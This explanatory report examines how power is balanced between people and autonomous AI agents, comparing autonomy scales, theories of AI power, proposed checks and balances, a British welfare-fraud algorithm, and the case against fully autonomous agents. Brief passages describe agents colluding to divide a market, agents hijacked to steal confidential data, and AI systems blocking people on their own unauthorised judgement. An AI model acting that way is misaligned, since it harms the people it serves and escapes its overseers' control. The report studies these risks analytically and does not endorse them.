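# Balancing power between people and autonomous AI agents

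## What it means for an AI agent to act for someone

An AI agent is software that takes a goal from somebody, makes its own plan and acts on other systems to carry it out. A chatbot can explain a phone tariff, while an agent built on the same language model can log in to the phone company's website, ask for a better price and change the contract. People, firms and governments now hand such work to agents, often without approving each step, and this has started an argument about power. Some writers hold that a healthy society needs a deliberate balance of power between people and AI agents, in which each centre of power can check the others and none can dominate. They disagree about how to achieve it. Some would limit how far agents may act alone, some would set up institutions that can inspect and overrule them, and others would give every person an agent to bargain for them. There is also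 a worry that people could lose their influence over society through many small handovers to agents, none of them alarming in itself.

### Agents, principals and third parties

The word "agent" has no settled definition. Lassiter and Bent point out in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) that computer scientists have used it in incompatible ways since the 1970s and that the leading companies still do. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Only OpenAI's wording refers to a person the agent acts for.

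Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, found companies applying the label "AI agent" to everything from a single prompt and response to customer support that runs over many steps. They define an agent as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", meaning that it works out what to do in a setting its programmers could not fully predict. The planning requirement is useful because it rules out a standing order at a bank, which can pay bills for decades without planning anything.

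This confusion also affects people who use agents. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some people misjudged when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go.

Suppose a mother who pays her household's phone bill asks an agent to get a cheaper contract. She is the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. Her son, who has a number on the same plan, and the phone company are third parties, because the agent's actions affect them even though they delegated nothing to it. Agents can also delegate tasks to other agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a "user" as any entity, human or AI, that issues the initial request, so if the household's agent calls on a price-comparison agent, it becomes that agent's user. The mother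 is still the principal, though she may never learn that the other agent exists.

### Capability and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do. Developers usually measure it by running the system on benchmark tasks and counting successes. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Power, discussed at more length below, concerns what an agent, or whoever controls it, can do to other people.

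Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. An agent that excels on benchmarks has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a fairly weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined chore. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends on the agent's tools. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has very little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it does sums in the background all day with nobody watching.

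It seems right to treat an agent's autonomy as a design choice separate from its capability, though the proposed test for autonomy somewhat blurs that distinction. An evaluator runs the agent on a task with no help. If the agent falls short of a set success rate, the evaluator gradually adds human involvement until it passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. But how much help an agent needs depends partly on its capability, so the test measures how much autonomy the agent could sustain, which may be well above what its developer allows.

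### Who controls the program

Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much the model's output determines what the program does. The last column of the table applies their levels to the household's phone contract.

| Level | What the model's output does | What people control | What the system controls | The phone contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple processor | Has no effect on the program's flow | Everything | Nothing | The model summarises the contract and the program prints the summary |
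| 2. Router | Picks the branch the program takes | How each function works | When it runs | The model labels the bill "fair" or "too high", and "too high" starts a price search |
| 3. Tool call | Determines how functions run | Which functions the program performs | How it performs them | The model fills in the search: data allowance, contract length, top price |
| 4. Multi-step agent | Determines whether the program continues and what it does next | Which functions exist | Which to use, when and how | The model searches, messages the company, reads the reply and tries again |
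| 5. Fully autonomous agent | Creates new code and runs it | Nothing | Everything | The model writes a script to move the family's numbers to a rival, a function nobody built |

Users and developers both lose control as agents become more autonomous. Users supply less input, and developers write less of the code that runs. The biggest change comes at the last step, when the model can write and run its own functions. Before then, an engineer can read through a multi-step agent's available functions and know every kind of action open to it, even if they can't predict the order. Once the model writes its own functions, there is no such list to read, and Mitchell and colleagues want development to stop at this point.

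### What is left for the user to do

Scales of this sort are older than language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them to the ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea machines. The levels of driving automation are another example. For agents, the framework adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, each named after the role left to the user.

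At every one of these levels, the phone contract is in the mother's name, so she is the first to lose money on a bad deal. Whether she can recover it from the agent's developer or the phone company is a separate legal question. Her chance of catching the mistake before it costs her anything changes from level to level.

As an operator, she plans and makes the decisions. She chooses which companies to approach, and the agent summarises an offer or drafts a message when she asks. It may suggest a step but does not take it until she approves. She can easily stop it, since it does little without her. If she signs a poor contract, she bears the consequences of her own decision, although that decision may have relied on a bad summary.

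A user who acts as a collaborator shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it, then the agent gathers offers while she talks to the current provider. Either of them may make a given decision, but she can see the agent's work and take it over at any time. She bears the consequences of the agent's mistakes as well as her own, and she has a fair opportunity to notice them.

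When she is a consultant, the agent leads. It asks whether she cares more about price or coverage, then plans and negotiates based on her answer. She can pause it and request changes, but she may have no way to take over and finish the negotiation herself. If the agent never asks whether the family travels abroad, she will have no occasion to say that they do, and she will pay the roaming charges.

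The Knight First Amendment Institute's web edition of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes a much smaller role for the user at the two highest levels. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires her consent. If she has told it only to ask before signing anything, she can block a signature by refusing, but the agent decides everything else alone. It may cancel the insurance on her son's phone without asking, and if he then drops the phone, she or he pays for the repair. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent could reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. This is a serious gap, since all of the user's protection at this level depends on it.

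An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but she cannot redirect the agent as it picks the provider, accepts the terms and transfers the household's phone numbers. The off-switch would stop the agent's next actions, but it would not cancel a two-year contract the agent signed a minute earlier. She pays for a contract nobody in the household has read, and her son, who never asked for the change, may lose his number for a day.

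The two scales can rank the same system differently. A coding agent that writes and runs new code but waits for a person's consent before each run would sit at or near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, but no higher than the approver level on Feng and colleagues' scale. A phone agent that loops unsupervised for months through a fixed menu of functions would rank low on the first scale and high on the second. "Full autonomy" therefore has more than one meaning. Mitchell and colleagues define it as creating and executing code beyond predefined constraints, while Feng and colleagues define it by a user who can only watch the system and switch it off. A definition broad enough for the wider argument is that the system decides what to do, when and how, and nobody can rely on a person to approve its actions or stop it. A system with an off-switch still meets this definition unless someone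 is watching and the switch works in time.

### Delegation and deference

Both scales measure what the agent does, not how hard the person thinks. In the phone example, the mother delegates whenever she hands over a decision or the task of carrying one out. She could also ask a chatbot which contract to choose and sign up for whatever it recommends. This would be deference, which means adopting an AI system's recommendation with little checking while still formally making the decision oneself.

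Terms in the literature can be misleading here. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "AI delegation" for what this report calls deference, where a person adopts an AI recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with limited verification, limited comparison with alternatives or reduced deliberation. Under their definition, asking an AI for background information is not delegation, but acting on the answer without looking further may be.

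It is useful to distinguish delegation from deference because either can occur without the other. An operator who follows every suggestion has formally delegated nothing but exercises hardly any judgment, while a principal who delegates a whole negotiation may have thought carefully about the limits she set. How common deference is remains unclear. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that most existing studies record people's intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and that few observe anyone relying on AI in a decision with real consequences. Older research on automation gives no reason to assume that people always defer, since some over-rely on machines and others abandon them after seeing a single error.

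### Power over other people

In this debate, power is the ability to shape what others can do, obtain or believe. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), distinguishes "power to", which is roughly ability, from "power over", which is a relation between agents. At a minimum, A has power over B if A can get B to do things that B would not otherwise do. A can do this by making B's life better or worse, changing B's options, or changing what B believes and wants. For example, a phone agent removes an option when it leaves the cheapest offer off its list, and it can change beliefs by describing the expensive plan as the sensible choice for families.

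Lazar measures such power along three dimensions. Degree is how substantial and robust the effects on B are, and they can range from changing the advertisements B sees to determining whether B lives. Scope is how much of B's life and how many of B's choices the power affects. Concentration depends on how many people the same A has power over. Power can be very low on one dimension and high on another. Lazar imagines someone who can shift each voter in an evenly split electorate by a fraction of a per cent. That person has almost no power over any one voter but a great deal over the electorate.

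An AI system's level of autonomy is a poor guide to its power. An agent running unsupervised in a sealed test environment has full autonomy but affects nobody. A chatbot that only gives advice could move an entire market if it advised a hundred million households on their phone contracts.

It is harder to say who holds that power. If software merely applies rules that its makers wrote, Lazar treats it as a tool and attributes the power to the people who deployed it. He thinks a system very likely has power itself if it can substantially affect someone, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. He does not require it to be conscious or a moral agent, and he regards ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases. This is open to dispute because the companies behind those models can retrain or withdraw them. Lazar would presumably reply that these systems act so fast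 and at such scale that controlling a system in general may not amount to effective control over what it does to a particular user. The claim that AI itself holds power depends heavily on that reply.

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR found in November that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but METR staff judged that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that such benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks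 that agents can finish in real, messier work.

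## The case for treating AI as a power that needs checks

Lazar allows that an AI system could hold power in its own right if nobody else effectively controls it. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go much further, arguing that some AI systems are already a fourth centre of power in society, alongside people, the state and business. They argue that governments should check these systems much as constitutions check presidents and parliaments. Most of the mechanisms they propose come from American constitutional law, and they limit their claims to liberal democracies with market economies, because checks and balances require a state that can distribute power.

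### Why the old categories fit badly

When lawmakers face a new technology, they ask what it resembles and apply the rules they already have for that. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call this the "analogy trap", and they think lawmakers have fallen into it several times with AI.

Regulators who treat AI as a product inspect it before it goes on sale. The EU's AI Act largely takes this approach. It sorts systems by their intended use and requires more safety assessment for riskier uses. By then the developer has already decided what the underlying model can do and who controls it, and the inspection barely examines either.

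If the law treats AI as a platform, like a social network, it gives each user rights to see how the system works, contest what it does and get redress. Those rights help someone whose loan application a system wrongly refused. They help much less when a system that ranks news changes what a whole country reads about, because no single reader has suffered a harm worth complaining about.

The comparison of AI to infrastructure draws on nuclear power and aviation, where engineers test and certify systems before use and monitor them afterwards. This approach requires engineers to predict how a system might fail. Nobody can do that with much confidence for a system that adapts to its users and connects to other systems.

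Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that AI systems now exert power directly, unlike the printing press, which amplified speech, or electricity, which powered industry. They therefore object to treating AI as a tool that people use.

The gaps the paper describes are real enough, but it is less clear that using several categories at once is a mistake. The paper's example of similar confusion is Bitcoin, which American authorities treat as property for tax purposes and as a commodity when they police trading in it. But the law often classifies one thing in two ways. A car is both taxable property and a danger to pedestrians, and this doesn't confuse anyone about what a car is. The paper's own remedy also relies on analogy, since it compares AI with companies and governments instead of with machines, so a lot depends on whether that comparison is any better.

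### When a system counts as an actor

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues ask when people in practice treat something as an actor, rather than starting from a philosophical definition of agency. Nobody believes a company has a mind, but workers, customers and officials found themselves bargaining with companies and answering to them, and the law came to let companies own property, sign contracts and go to court.

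Their test for AI has three parts: other actors must orient their behaviour around the system's operations, treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and be unable to easily bypass or override it. A hiring manager who sees only the candidates that a screening program lets through is in this position, as is a bank that freezes an account because its fraud detector raised an alarm.

A market shapes behaviour far more than any fraud detector does, but it fails the test because prices emerge from what many people do, and nobody can trace a decision back to the market as a distinct entity. An AI system is a particular model trained on particular data, and someone can point to its outputs and dispute them.

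The systems that pass tend to pool information from huge numbers of people, carry value judgements in their training data and design, and work in ways that even their operators cannot fully explain. They also tend to become hard to remove, because organisations change their procedures and retrain their staff around them. Some set norms, as when applicants rewrite their CVs to get past an automated screen.

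The test doesn't require a system to have a goal or make a plan. A navigation app that reroutes half a city's drivers passes easily, while the household agent that negotiates a phone contract may not, since hardly anyone has to arrange their life around it. The result also depends on whose position is considered. The mother can overrule her phone agent at any time, but her son, who did not hire it, may find it much harder to do so.

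### Four actors and five kinds of power

The resulting model has four actors: People, the State, Enterprises and AI. A university or charity is grouped with whichever of the first three funds it and holds it to account. "AI" covers many separate systems, just as "Enterprises" covers many rival firms.

Each actor can use five kinds of power, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues give examples for every combination. The table shortens their list.

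| Kind of power | People | The State | Enterprises | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic: granting or withholding resources | Labour, consumer demand | Taxes, spending, market rules | Capital, prices, jobs | Buying without a person, steering the flow of resources |
| Epistemic: controlling data and what passes for fact | Citizens' expertise, open-source knowledge | Official statistics, research funding | Data ownership, secret algorithms | Synthetic data, inferences from models |
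| Narrative: shaping how people read the facts | Culture, the arts, social movements | Public communication, censorship | Marketing, platform design | Ranking of content, synthetic media, AI companions |
| Authoritative: commanding with accepted legitimacy | Voting, jury service | Courts, police, sovereignty | Contracts, management | Decisions that others have delegated |
| Physical: force and control of space | Mass protest, self-defence | The military, infrastructure | Factories, logistics | Robots, control of machinery |

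They think AI is currently strongest in epistemic and narrative power. Epistemic power worries them most because it strengthens the other kinds. Whoever supplies the facts can profit from them in a market, choose the evidence that reaches a minister, or pick the targets for a weapon.

They then list the means by which each actor can check the other three.

| Who acts | On People | On the State | On Enterprises | On AI |
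|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | Votes, protest, civil disobedience | Boycotts, strikes, lawsuits | Refusing to adopt it, steering it with prompts, adversarial use |
| The State | Law enforcement, surveillance | – | Regulation, antitrust, taxes | Bans, export controls, nationalisation, kill switches |
| Enterprises | Product design, pricing, targeted marketing | Lobbying, donations, owning infrastructure the state needs | – | Development, ownership, control of training data, throttling |
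| AI | Manipulating choices, eroding attention, polarising norms | Outpacing regulation, spreading misinformation | Automating decisions, disrupting markets, displacing labour | – |

Officials are meant to use the tables to find the cell where power is shifting, then look for a lever that would push it back. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues work through three examples. For recommender systems that shape public understanding faster than the state can respond, they suggest transparency rules, public media and some friction on viral posts. When governments bring in AI surveillance during an emergency and keep it afterwards, the proposed remedy is an expiry date and a review board that can withdraw permission. Where firms use algorithms to set pay and schedules faster than workers can organise, they propose bargaining rights that cover the algorithm. In two of the three examples, the party gaining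 power is a government or a company.

### Borrowed legitimacy

Power lasts longer when the people under it accept it. A government can point to elections and the rule of law, and a company to customers who chose it and shareholders who can remove its managers. An AI system has no comparable basis for acceptance. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that it gains authority when people delegate their judgement to it because they assume its results are neutral and efficient. They call this "delegated procedural legitimacy". It is "procedural" because people accept the system on the strength of a process that looks correct, without having debated its authority and agreed to it.

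Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues consider the legitimacy of automated decision-makers fragile because the systems cannot repair it themselves. A minister who makes a terrible decision can explain it, apologise, promise reform or resign. An algorithm can do none of these in any way that would restore trust, so people outside the system have to restore it. Failures also undermine the standing of the system's decisions, whereas an office keeps its authority when its database breaks. They therefore want auditors, oversight bodies and channels for appeal built around any system that makes decisions about people.

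### The housing benefit algorithm

One of their examples is an automated fraud-detection system at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). They say it wrongly flagged around 200,000 legitimate welfare claims and affected vulnerable households most. Claimants had no meaningful way to object, because frontline staff relied on the system's opaque outputs. Public criticism eventually forced DWP to pause parts of the system. They conclude that "the institutional chain of accountability collapses into code".

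The headline number in The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) is accurate and comes from official figures that a campaign group obtained under freedom of information law. Over three years, more than 200,000 people had their housing benefit investigated although their claims were in order. The algorithm scored each claim on details such as the claimant's age, gender, number of children and type of tenancy. Council staff then contacted the people it flagged, asked for evidence and recalculated the benefit if necessary.

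In the pilot, 64% of the flagged claims were wrong. In use, that share fell to 37% in 2020–21, then was 34% the next year and 37% the year after. Checks that saved nothing cost about £4.4 million, or roughly £22 for each person wrongly investigated. Overall, the reviews still returned £2.71 for every pound spent in 2021–22.

Much of the rest of the story seems to be about other systems. According to the Guardian, the housing benefit tool "does not use artificial intelligence or machine-learning". DWP stopped routinely suspending payments of Universal Credit, a different benefit, based on the output of a separate AI detector. Big Issue reported that a DWP official told MPs the department had made this change after feedback from claimants and elected representatives.

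The evidence of bias also comes from Universal Credit. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal assessment that found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, although DWP saw no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. The best evidence that claimants struggled to object comes from Stevens's *Risky business*, which describes people whose Universal Credit stopped for months, some with almost no explanation.

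For housing benefit, a person reviewed every flag and found nothing wrong with the claim about two times in three. An unnecessary investigation can frighten someone who depends on the money, but officials did not simply accept the program's output, and the chain of accountability remained. Campaigners obtained the figures, and MPs questioned a named official in the Universal Credit dispute. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* records that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found the department had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning, and that DWP then promised to publish its analysis of bias. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, also asked DWP about possible discrimination by nationality. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) lists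 the outcome as no further action. These checks may seem slow and too gentle, but each targeted DWP and ran through ordinary political channels.

The case is also hard to reconcile with the claim of fragility. The housing benefit tool missed its promised accuracy by a wide margin three years running, but no collapse of trust ended its use. DWP widened its use of AI in Universal Credit over the same period. A likely reason is that the "we" who delegate judgement to AI are often not the people affected by it. Here DWP was the principal, and the claimants were third parties who had never given a mandate and so could not withdraw it.

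Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues give a better example, the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020 after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after an outcry the government went back to teachers' assessments. The students could protest together because they all got their grades at the same time, whereas benefit claimants hear about investigations one household at a time. That may be why a bad tool can keep its borrowed authority for years.

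### A federal design for AI

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues compare the dispute between people who want AI developed freely and people who want it firmly controlled to one from the founding of the United States. Jefferson wanted power spread out to protect liberty, while Hamilton wanted it centralised to hold the country together. Madison's constitution accommodated both aims in one system, and they propose the same kind of settlement for AI.

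In the distributed layer, a community could refuse an AI system after an assessment of its local impact, much as some communities can reject a building project. Open-source, public and private developers would compete. People could override an AI system wherever the stakes are high, and its authority to decide would lapse unless someone renewed it.

The central layer would place a fiduciary duty on those who deploy AI, which is a legal duty to act in the interest of the people affected. An independent body could demand documents and impose sanctions. Some decisions, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims, might be closed to AI altogether. Public AI infrastructure would also keep citizens and the state from depending entirely on what companies choose to offer.

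Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want continuous monitoring of all five kinds of power to track which actor is gaining, how abruptly, and whether a gain in one kind spills into another. For instance, control of data might lead to control of the public narrative, which could then weaken a government's authority. Some triggers for intervention would be numerical, such as a market concentration index passing a set level, while others would require judgement, such as deciding that a check has repeatedly failed. People affected by a system could also raise the alarm. The response might be to centralise authority when AI advances quickly and creates risks for everyone, or to decentralise it when the rules have become too rigid.

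They concede that this could turn into "governance theater", with committees multiplying while decisions stall, so they want the central bodies to be small and powerful. They don't specify any thresholds or a rule for deciding who reads the measurements.

The housing benefit tool shows that choosing a quantitative trigger requires a value judgement. If the tool's authority had lapsed every year unless DWP could justify renewal, a rule requiring at least half its flags to be correct would have ended it after the first year, when 37% were. A rule requiring reviews to save more than they cost would have kept it going in 2021–22, when they returned £2.71 for every pound spent. Both rules are sensible, but only the first gives any weight to the burden on wrongly investigated claimants, and monitoring cannot determine whether that burden should count.

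### The system or its owner

The company that owns a powerful AI model trains it, chooses what it should aim for, can restrict or withdraw it, and collects the revenue. If officials start describing the model as an actor, the company may be able to shift responsibility for its own decisions onto the model.

Lazar gives examples that support this objection. When Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk decides to adjust a feed, the change reaches enormous numbers of people. Northpointe, the firm behind a tool that helps American courts predict reoffending, had to choose between definitions of fairness, and its choice affected thousands of cases. Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, found that one in three councils at one time used risk-scoring software, bought from private companies, for housing benefit and council tax support. A claimant with a grievance needs to know about the vendor, and hearing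 that AI is now a societal actor would not help much.

Some of the wording in *The Digital Gorilla* also suggests that AI and companies are less separate than the paper supposes. Its case for public infrastructure uses the phrase "Enterprise-controlled AI actors", and its table of checks lists ownership among the ways companies restrain AI. Even the recommender systems that the table presents as AI's own challenge to the state mostly belong to platforms that can retune them.

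Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues reply that their claim is "functional, not ontological". They are describing how institutions behave around AI, without granting it personhood, consciousness or moral status. This should satisfy anyone worried about rights for robots, but people who raise the objection about owners already accept that AI systems have large effects and are asking who controls those systems.

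Their model supports a stronger answer. It gives enterprises their own column, so an official who uses the tables properly has to examine the company as well as the AI system. People also generally treat a large corporation's power as its own, even though shareholders own the corporation. But the comparison with corporations is limited. The law lets companies own property and appear in court, so an injured person can sue the company itself. An AI system can do neither, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues expressly leave accountability for harm to later work.

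Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, draw a distinction from computer science that makes the disagreement more precise. They count a population of agents as a society of its own only if the agents pursue individual objectives, live under shared rules, decide for themselves, and interact in large numbers over time. A user may still set the goal, provided the agents remain the main decision-makers. Trading programs on a stock exchange don't meet that last condition. They compete in great numbers under strict rules, but they carry out strategies that people wrote in advance, so Lee and colleagues describe the result as a society of the firms that operate them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, by contrast, list high-frequency trading among the things that AI does as an actor.

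Lee and colleagues do not think a full society of agents exists yet. The closest example they discuss is Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. Moltbook has enough agents, but outsiders cannot tell from the public record how much the agents decide and how much their users tell them to write.

By this standard the housing benefit tool was plainly DWP's instrument. Lazar would presumably agree, since he treats software that applies pre-programmed rules as a tool of the people behind it. The Universal Credit detector is a closer call because it learned its patterns from data, but a person still made each refusal. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that over three years DWP officials rejected about 7,000 advance requests that the model had marked as high-risk.

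The harder cases are those in which nobody chose the outcome. Lee and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers gave language-model agents competing profit goals and the agents divided the market between them without being told to. In other experiments, populations of agents settled on shared biases that the individual agents did not have. The owner of one of those agents would be responsible for deploying it, but it would be odd to say that the owner had exercised the power to fix the market. The evidence so far is thin. The market experiments often involved only two agents and a fixed protocol, so they were much simpler than a real economy.

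The two sides are to some extent answering different questions. The actor test concerns the people who have to live with a system's outputs, while Lazar's test of effective control concerns whoever runs it. A claimant flagged by the housing benefit tool could not override it, but DWP could have switched it off. Claimants were therefore subject to a power that needed a check, and the check belonged on DWP because it controlled the tool. For most of the systems Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues discuss, checks should likewise apply to the owner. Checks on the system itself, such as limits on what it may touch, become necessary when the owner cannot foresee what it will do or stop it in time. How often that happens is an empirical question, which calling a system an "actor" does not help to answer.

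Rules can still be useful while the question of ownership is unsettled. Lee and colleagues argue that safety depends partly on the institutions in which agents operate. They cite an experiment in which curbing collusion between agents required strictly enforcing such rules.

### Measuring the balance

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest indicators of the balance of power, including market concentration, the geographic spread of computing power, the rate at which people found companies, and public trust. All of these can be quantified, but they mostly measure something other than the balance between AI and people.

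Market concentration is the most developed of these measures. Competition authorities commonly square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the results, so four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. The score is the same whether the firms' AI systems decide one loan application in a hundred or every application in the country, because the index compares companies only with one another. The number of new companies rises and falls with interest rates. The measures also lack a common unit in which a loss of narrative power could offset a gain in economic power, so nobody can add up the table and conclude that AI holds a fifth of the total.

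Measuring one system at a time is more promising. An auditor could roughly rate the housing benefit tool on Lazar's degree, scope and concentration of power. Its degree was moderate, since a flag led to an investigation and perhaps a recalculation. Its scope was a single benefit. Its concentration was high, because one department's model scored claims across many councils. Repeating the ratings each year would show how they changed. This record would cover particular powers over particular people rather than society's overall balance of power, but it would be much easier to act on.

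### What it would mean for AI to check people

In a strict balance of power, every actor checks every other. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that AI checks the other three actors and that they check it, and they hope for institutions in which all four constrain one another. But the bottom row of their table lists manipulation, eroded attention and polarised norms as what AI does to people. These harm people, but they don't check them in the way a court checks a government when it strikes down an unlawful order.

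Fraud detectors and image generators are better candidates for AI that acts as a check on people. A fraud detector that freezes an account may stop a thief. Lazar describes image generators that refuse to depict a celebrity or produce sexual material. He regards this as a way of governing users, because the model applies vague terms of service and offers no appeal. Some of these refusals are surely useful. But in each case a bank or an AI company decided what to forbid, so the check on people comes from the company.

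A system that blocked people on its own unauthorised judgement would be a different matter. By the reasoning of Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, AI has only the legitimacy that others give it, so such a system would have none. Their proposals are more cautious than their talk of four powers that restrain one another. They would let communities veto AI, let people override it and let its authority expire, but they never give it a right to overrule anyone. The proposals amount to human supervision of AI and deliberately leave people with more power than AI.

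Lazar's standards for justifying power suggest why that may be the right place for it. He asks whether someone with power uses it for good ends, follows a fair procedure, and is the right party to hold it. An AI system that stopped an official from doing something foolish might do well on the first two standards, but to meet the third it would need a mandate from the people it governs. Neither Lazar nor Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe how it could get one.

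## The case against building fully autonomous agents

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose checks for existing AI systems, while Mitchell and colleagues argue that fully autonomous agents should not be built. They accept agents that plan and act under some human control, but object to the top level of their five-level scale, where a model writes new code and runs it "beyond predefined constraints". They argue that the risks to people grow with each step up the scale.

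### Fourteen values

Mitchell and colleagues base this on a review of what others have written about agents. They gathered statements about what agents are, what they can do, and what good or harm they might bring. Some came from industry surveys of how professionals use agents, others from case studies of deployed systems and from news articles. They picked out recurring values, such as saving the user time, and settled on fourteen for which the material described a benefit, a risk or both. Then they worked out how increasing autonomy would affect each value.

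They found three patterns. Some risks are inherent, meaning they come from the underlying model and are present at every level of autonomy. Others are amplified, because autonomy makes an existing weakness worse. For some values the effects are mixed, and more autonomy brings both new risks and new opportunities. A value can show more than one pattern.

| As autonomy increases | Risk also inherited from the model | Risk not marked as inherited |
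|---|---|---|
| Risk grows | Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust, truthfulness | Flexibility, privacy, safety, security |
| Effects are mixed | Equity, sustainability | Assistiveness, efficiency, relevance |

A language model can state a falsehood at any level of autonomy, but the risk can grow as autonomy increases. If the program only prints the text, a person can check it, but a multi-step agent may take several more steps based on the mistake before anyone looks. The effect on sustainability is mixed because the models use a lot of energy and water, while a more autonomous system might find a solution to a climate problem that people had missed.

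Mitchell and colleagues list no benefits for trust; in the work they reviewed, they found only calls for developers to make agents trustworthy. The risk is that people are more likely to believe a false answer from a system that is usually right. Misplaced trust can also lead to further harm. For example, an attacker who hijacks a trusted agent and steals confidential information can use that information to damage the owner's reputation or finances and to find more victims.

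The paper's sorting is somewhat inconsistent. The table above follows the main text, but the appendix marks equity as a growing risk and humanlikeness as mixed.

### Three values, level by level

The appendix takes each value through all five levels. The entries for safety, privacy and efficiency, shortened here, show how the argument builds.

| Level | Safety | Privacy | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
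| 1. Simple processor | Clear limits, full human oversight | Strictly limited access to data | Fast and predictable, but only for basic operations |
| 2. Router | Few possible actions, contained risks | Several sources, with thorough logging | Sends tasks to the right place, at some overhead |
| 3. Tool call | Tools may combine harmfully | Tools may combine data unexpectedly | Runs tools in parallel, but they may compete for resources |
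| 4. Multi-step agent | Nobody can predict or prevent all the interactions | Data flows allow detailed profiling of the user | Improves whole workflows, but fixing errors takes a long time |
| 5. Fully autonomous agent | No limit on harmful actions | Unrestricted access and sharing | The most automation possible, with unpredictable use of resources |

Safety gets worse mainly because harmless actions can combine to cause harm. In the household phone contract example, cancelling the old plan and ordering a new one are both reasonable, but if the new plan starts a week later, the son has no phone for that week. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent operating a computer through its ordinary screen has the same control as a human user. It can delete files or spend money from a stored card without triggering a warning.

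Privacy suffers because a useful agent needs a lot of information about its user, including where she is going and whom she is meeting. Margaret Mitchell gave an example in the Institute for Security and Technology's interview *The Coming Age of Agentic AI* (2025). Some people use agents to summarise their email, and others use them to post on social media. An agent that did both could publish something a friend had written in confidence, and could add plausible invented details. The friend would be exposed without ever having agreed to use an agent.

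Whether greater autonomy improves efficiency depends on how accurate the agent is. An accurate agent saves more time as it takes on more of the work, but an inaccurate one can leave a long chain of errors, and finding the first error may take longer than doing the job by hand.

All of this is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues did not count and compare the harms from agents at different levels. The bottom row of their table also describes the worst that could happen, while the top row describes a program working normally. Writing code doesn't by itself give a program access to anybody's data. An agent that writes and runs programs on a computer with no internet connection and no personal files can leak much less than a level-three assistant with the password to the mother's email. The table therefore partly reflects what an agent can access, which a developer can set separately from its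 autonomy.

Counting how many of the fourteen values get worse doesn't help much either, because privacy, security, safety and trust overlap so heavily that a single leaked inbox would count against all four.

The argument about security is stronger because it doesn't depend on counting incidents. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent at the fifth level can create new code, which may open a breach that its developers did not foresee. That risk is a reason to treat the fifth level differently.

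Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" of fully autonomous agents. This is hard to reconcile with their appendix, which lists complete automation of complex processes, full awareness of context and possible breakthroughs on climate as benefits of the fifth level. They may mean that the benefits don't outweigh the risks, or that an agent one level down could provide nearly all of those benefits. The second reading is reasonable for a phone contract, where a fixed set of functions is probably enough, but much less convincing for programming, where the job is to write and run new code. In the interview, Mitchell herself described a system that could write a game on request and have it ready to play immediately.

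### The nuclear false alarm

Mitchell and colleagues cite a precedent from the Cold War. In 1980, they write, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations and command posts prepared for war, until people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. However, the article cited in their footnote, by UPI (2019), dates the report of more than 2,000 missiles to 9 November 1979.

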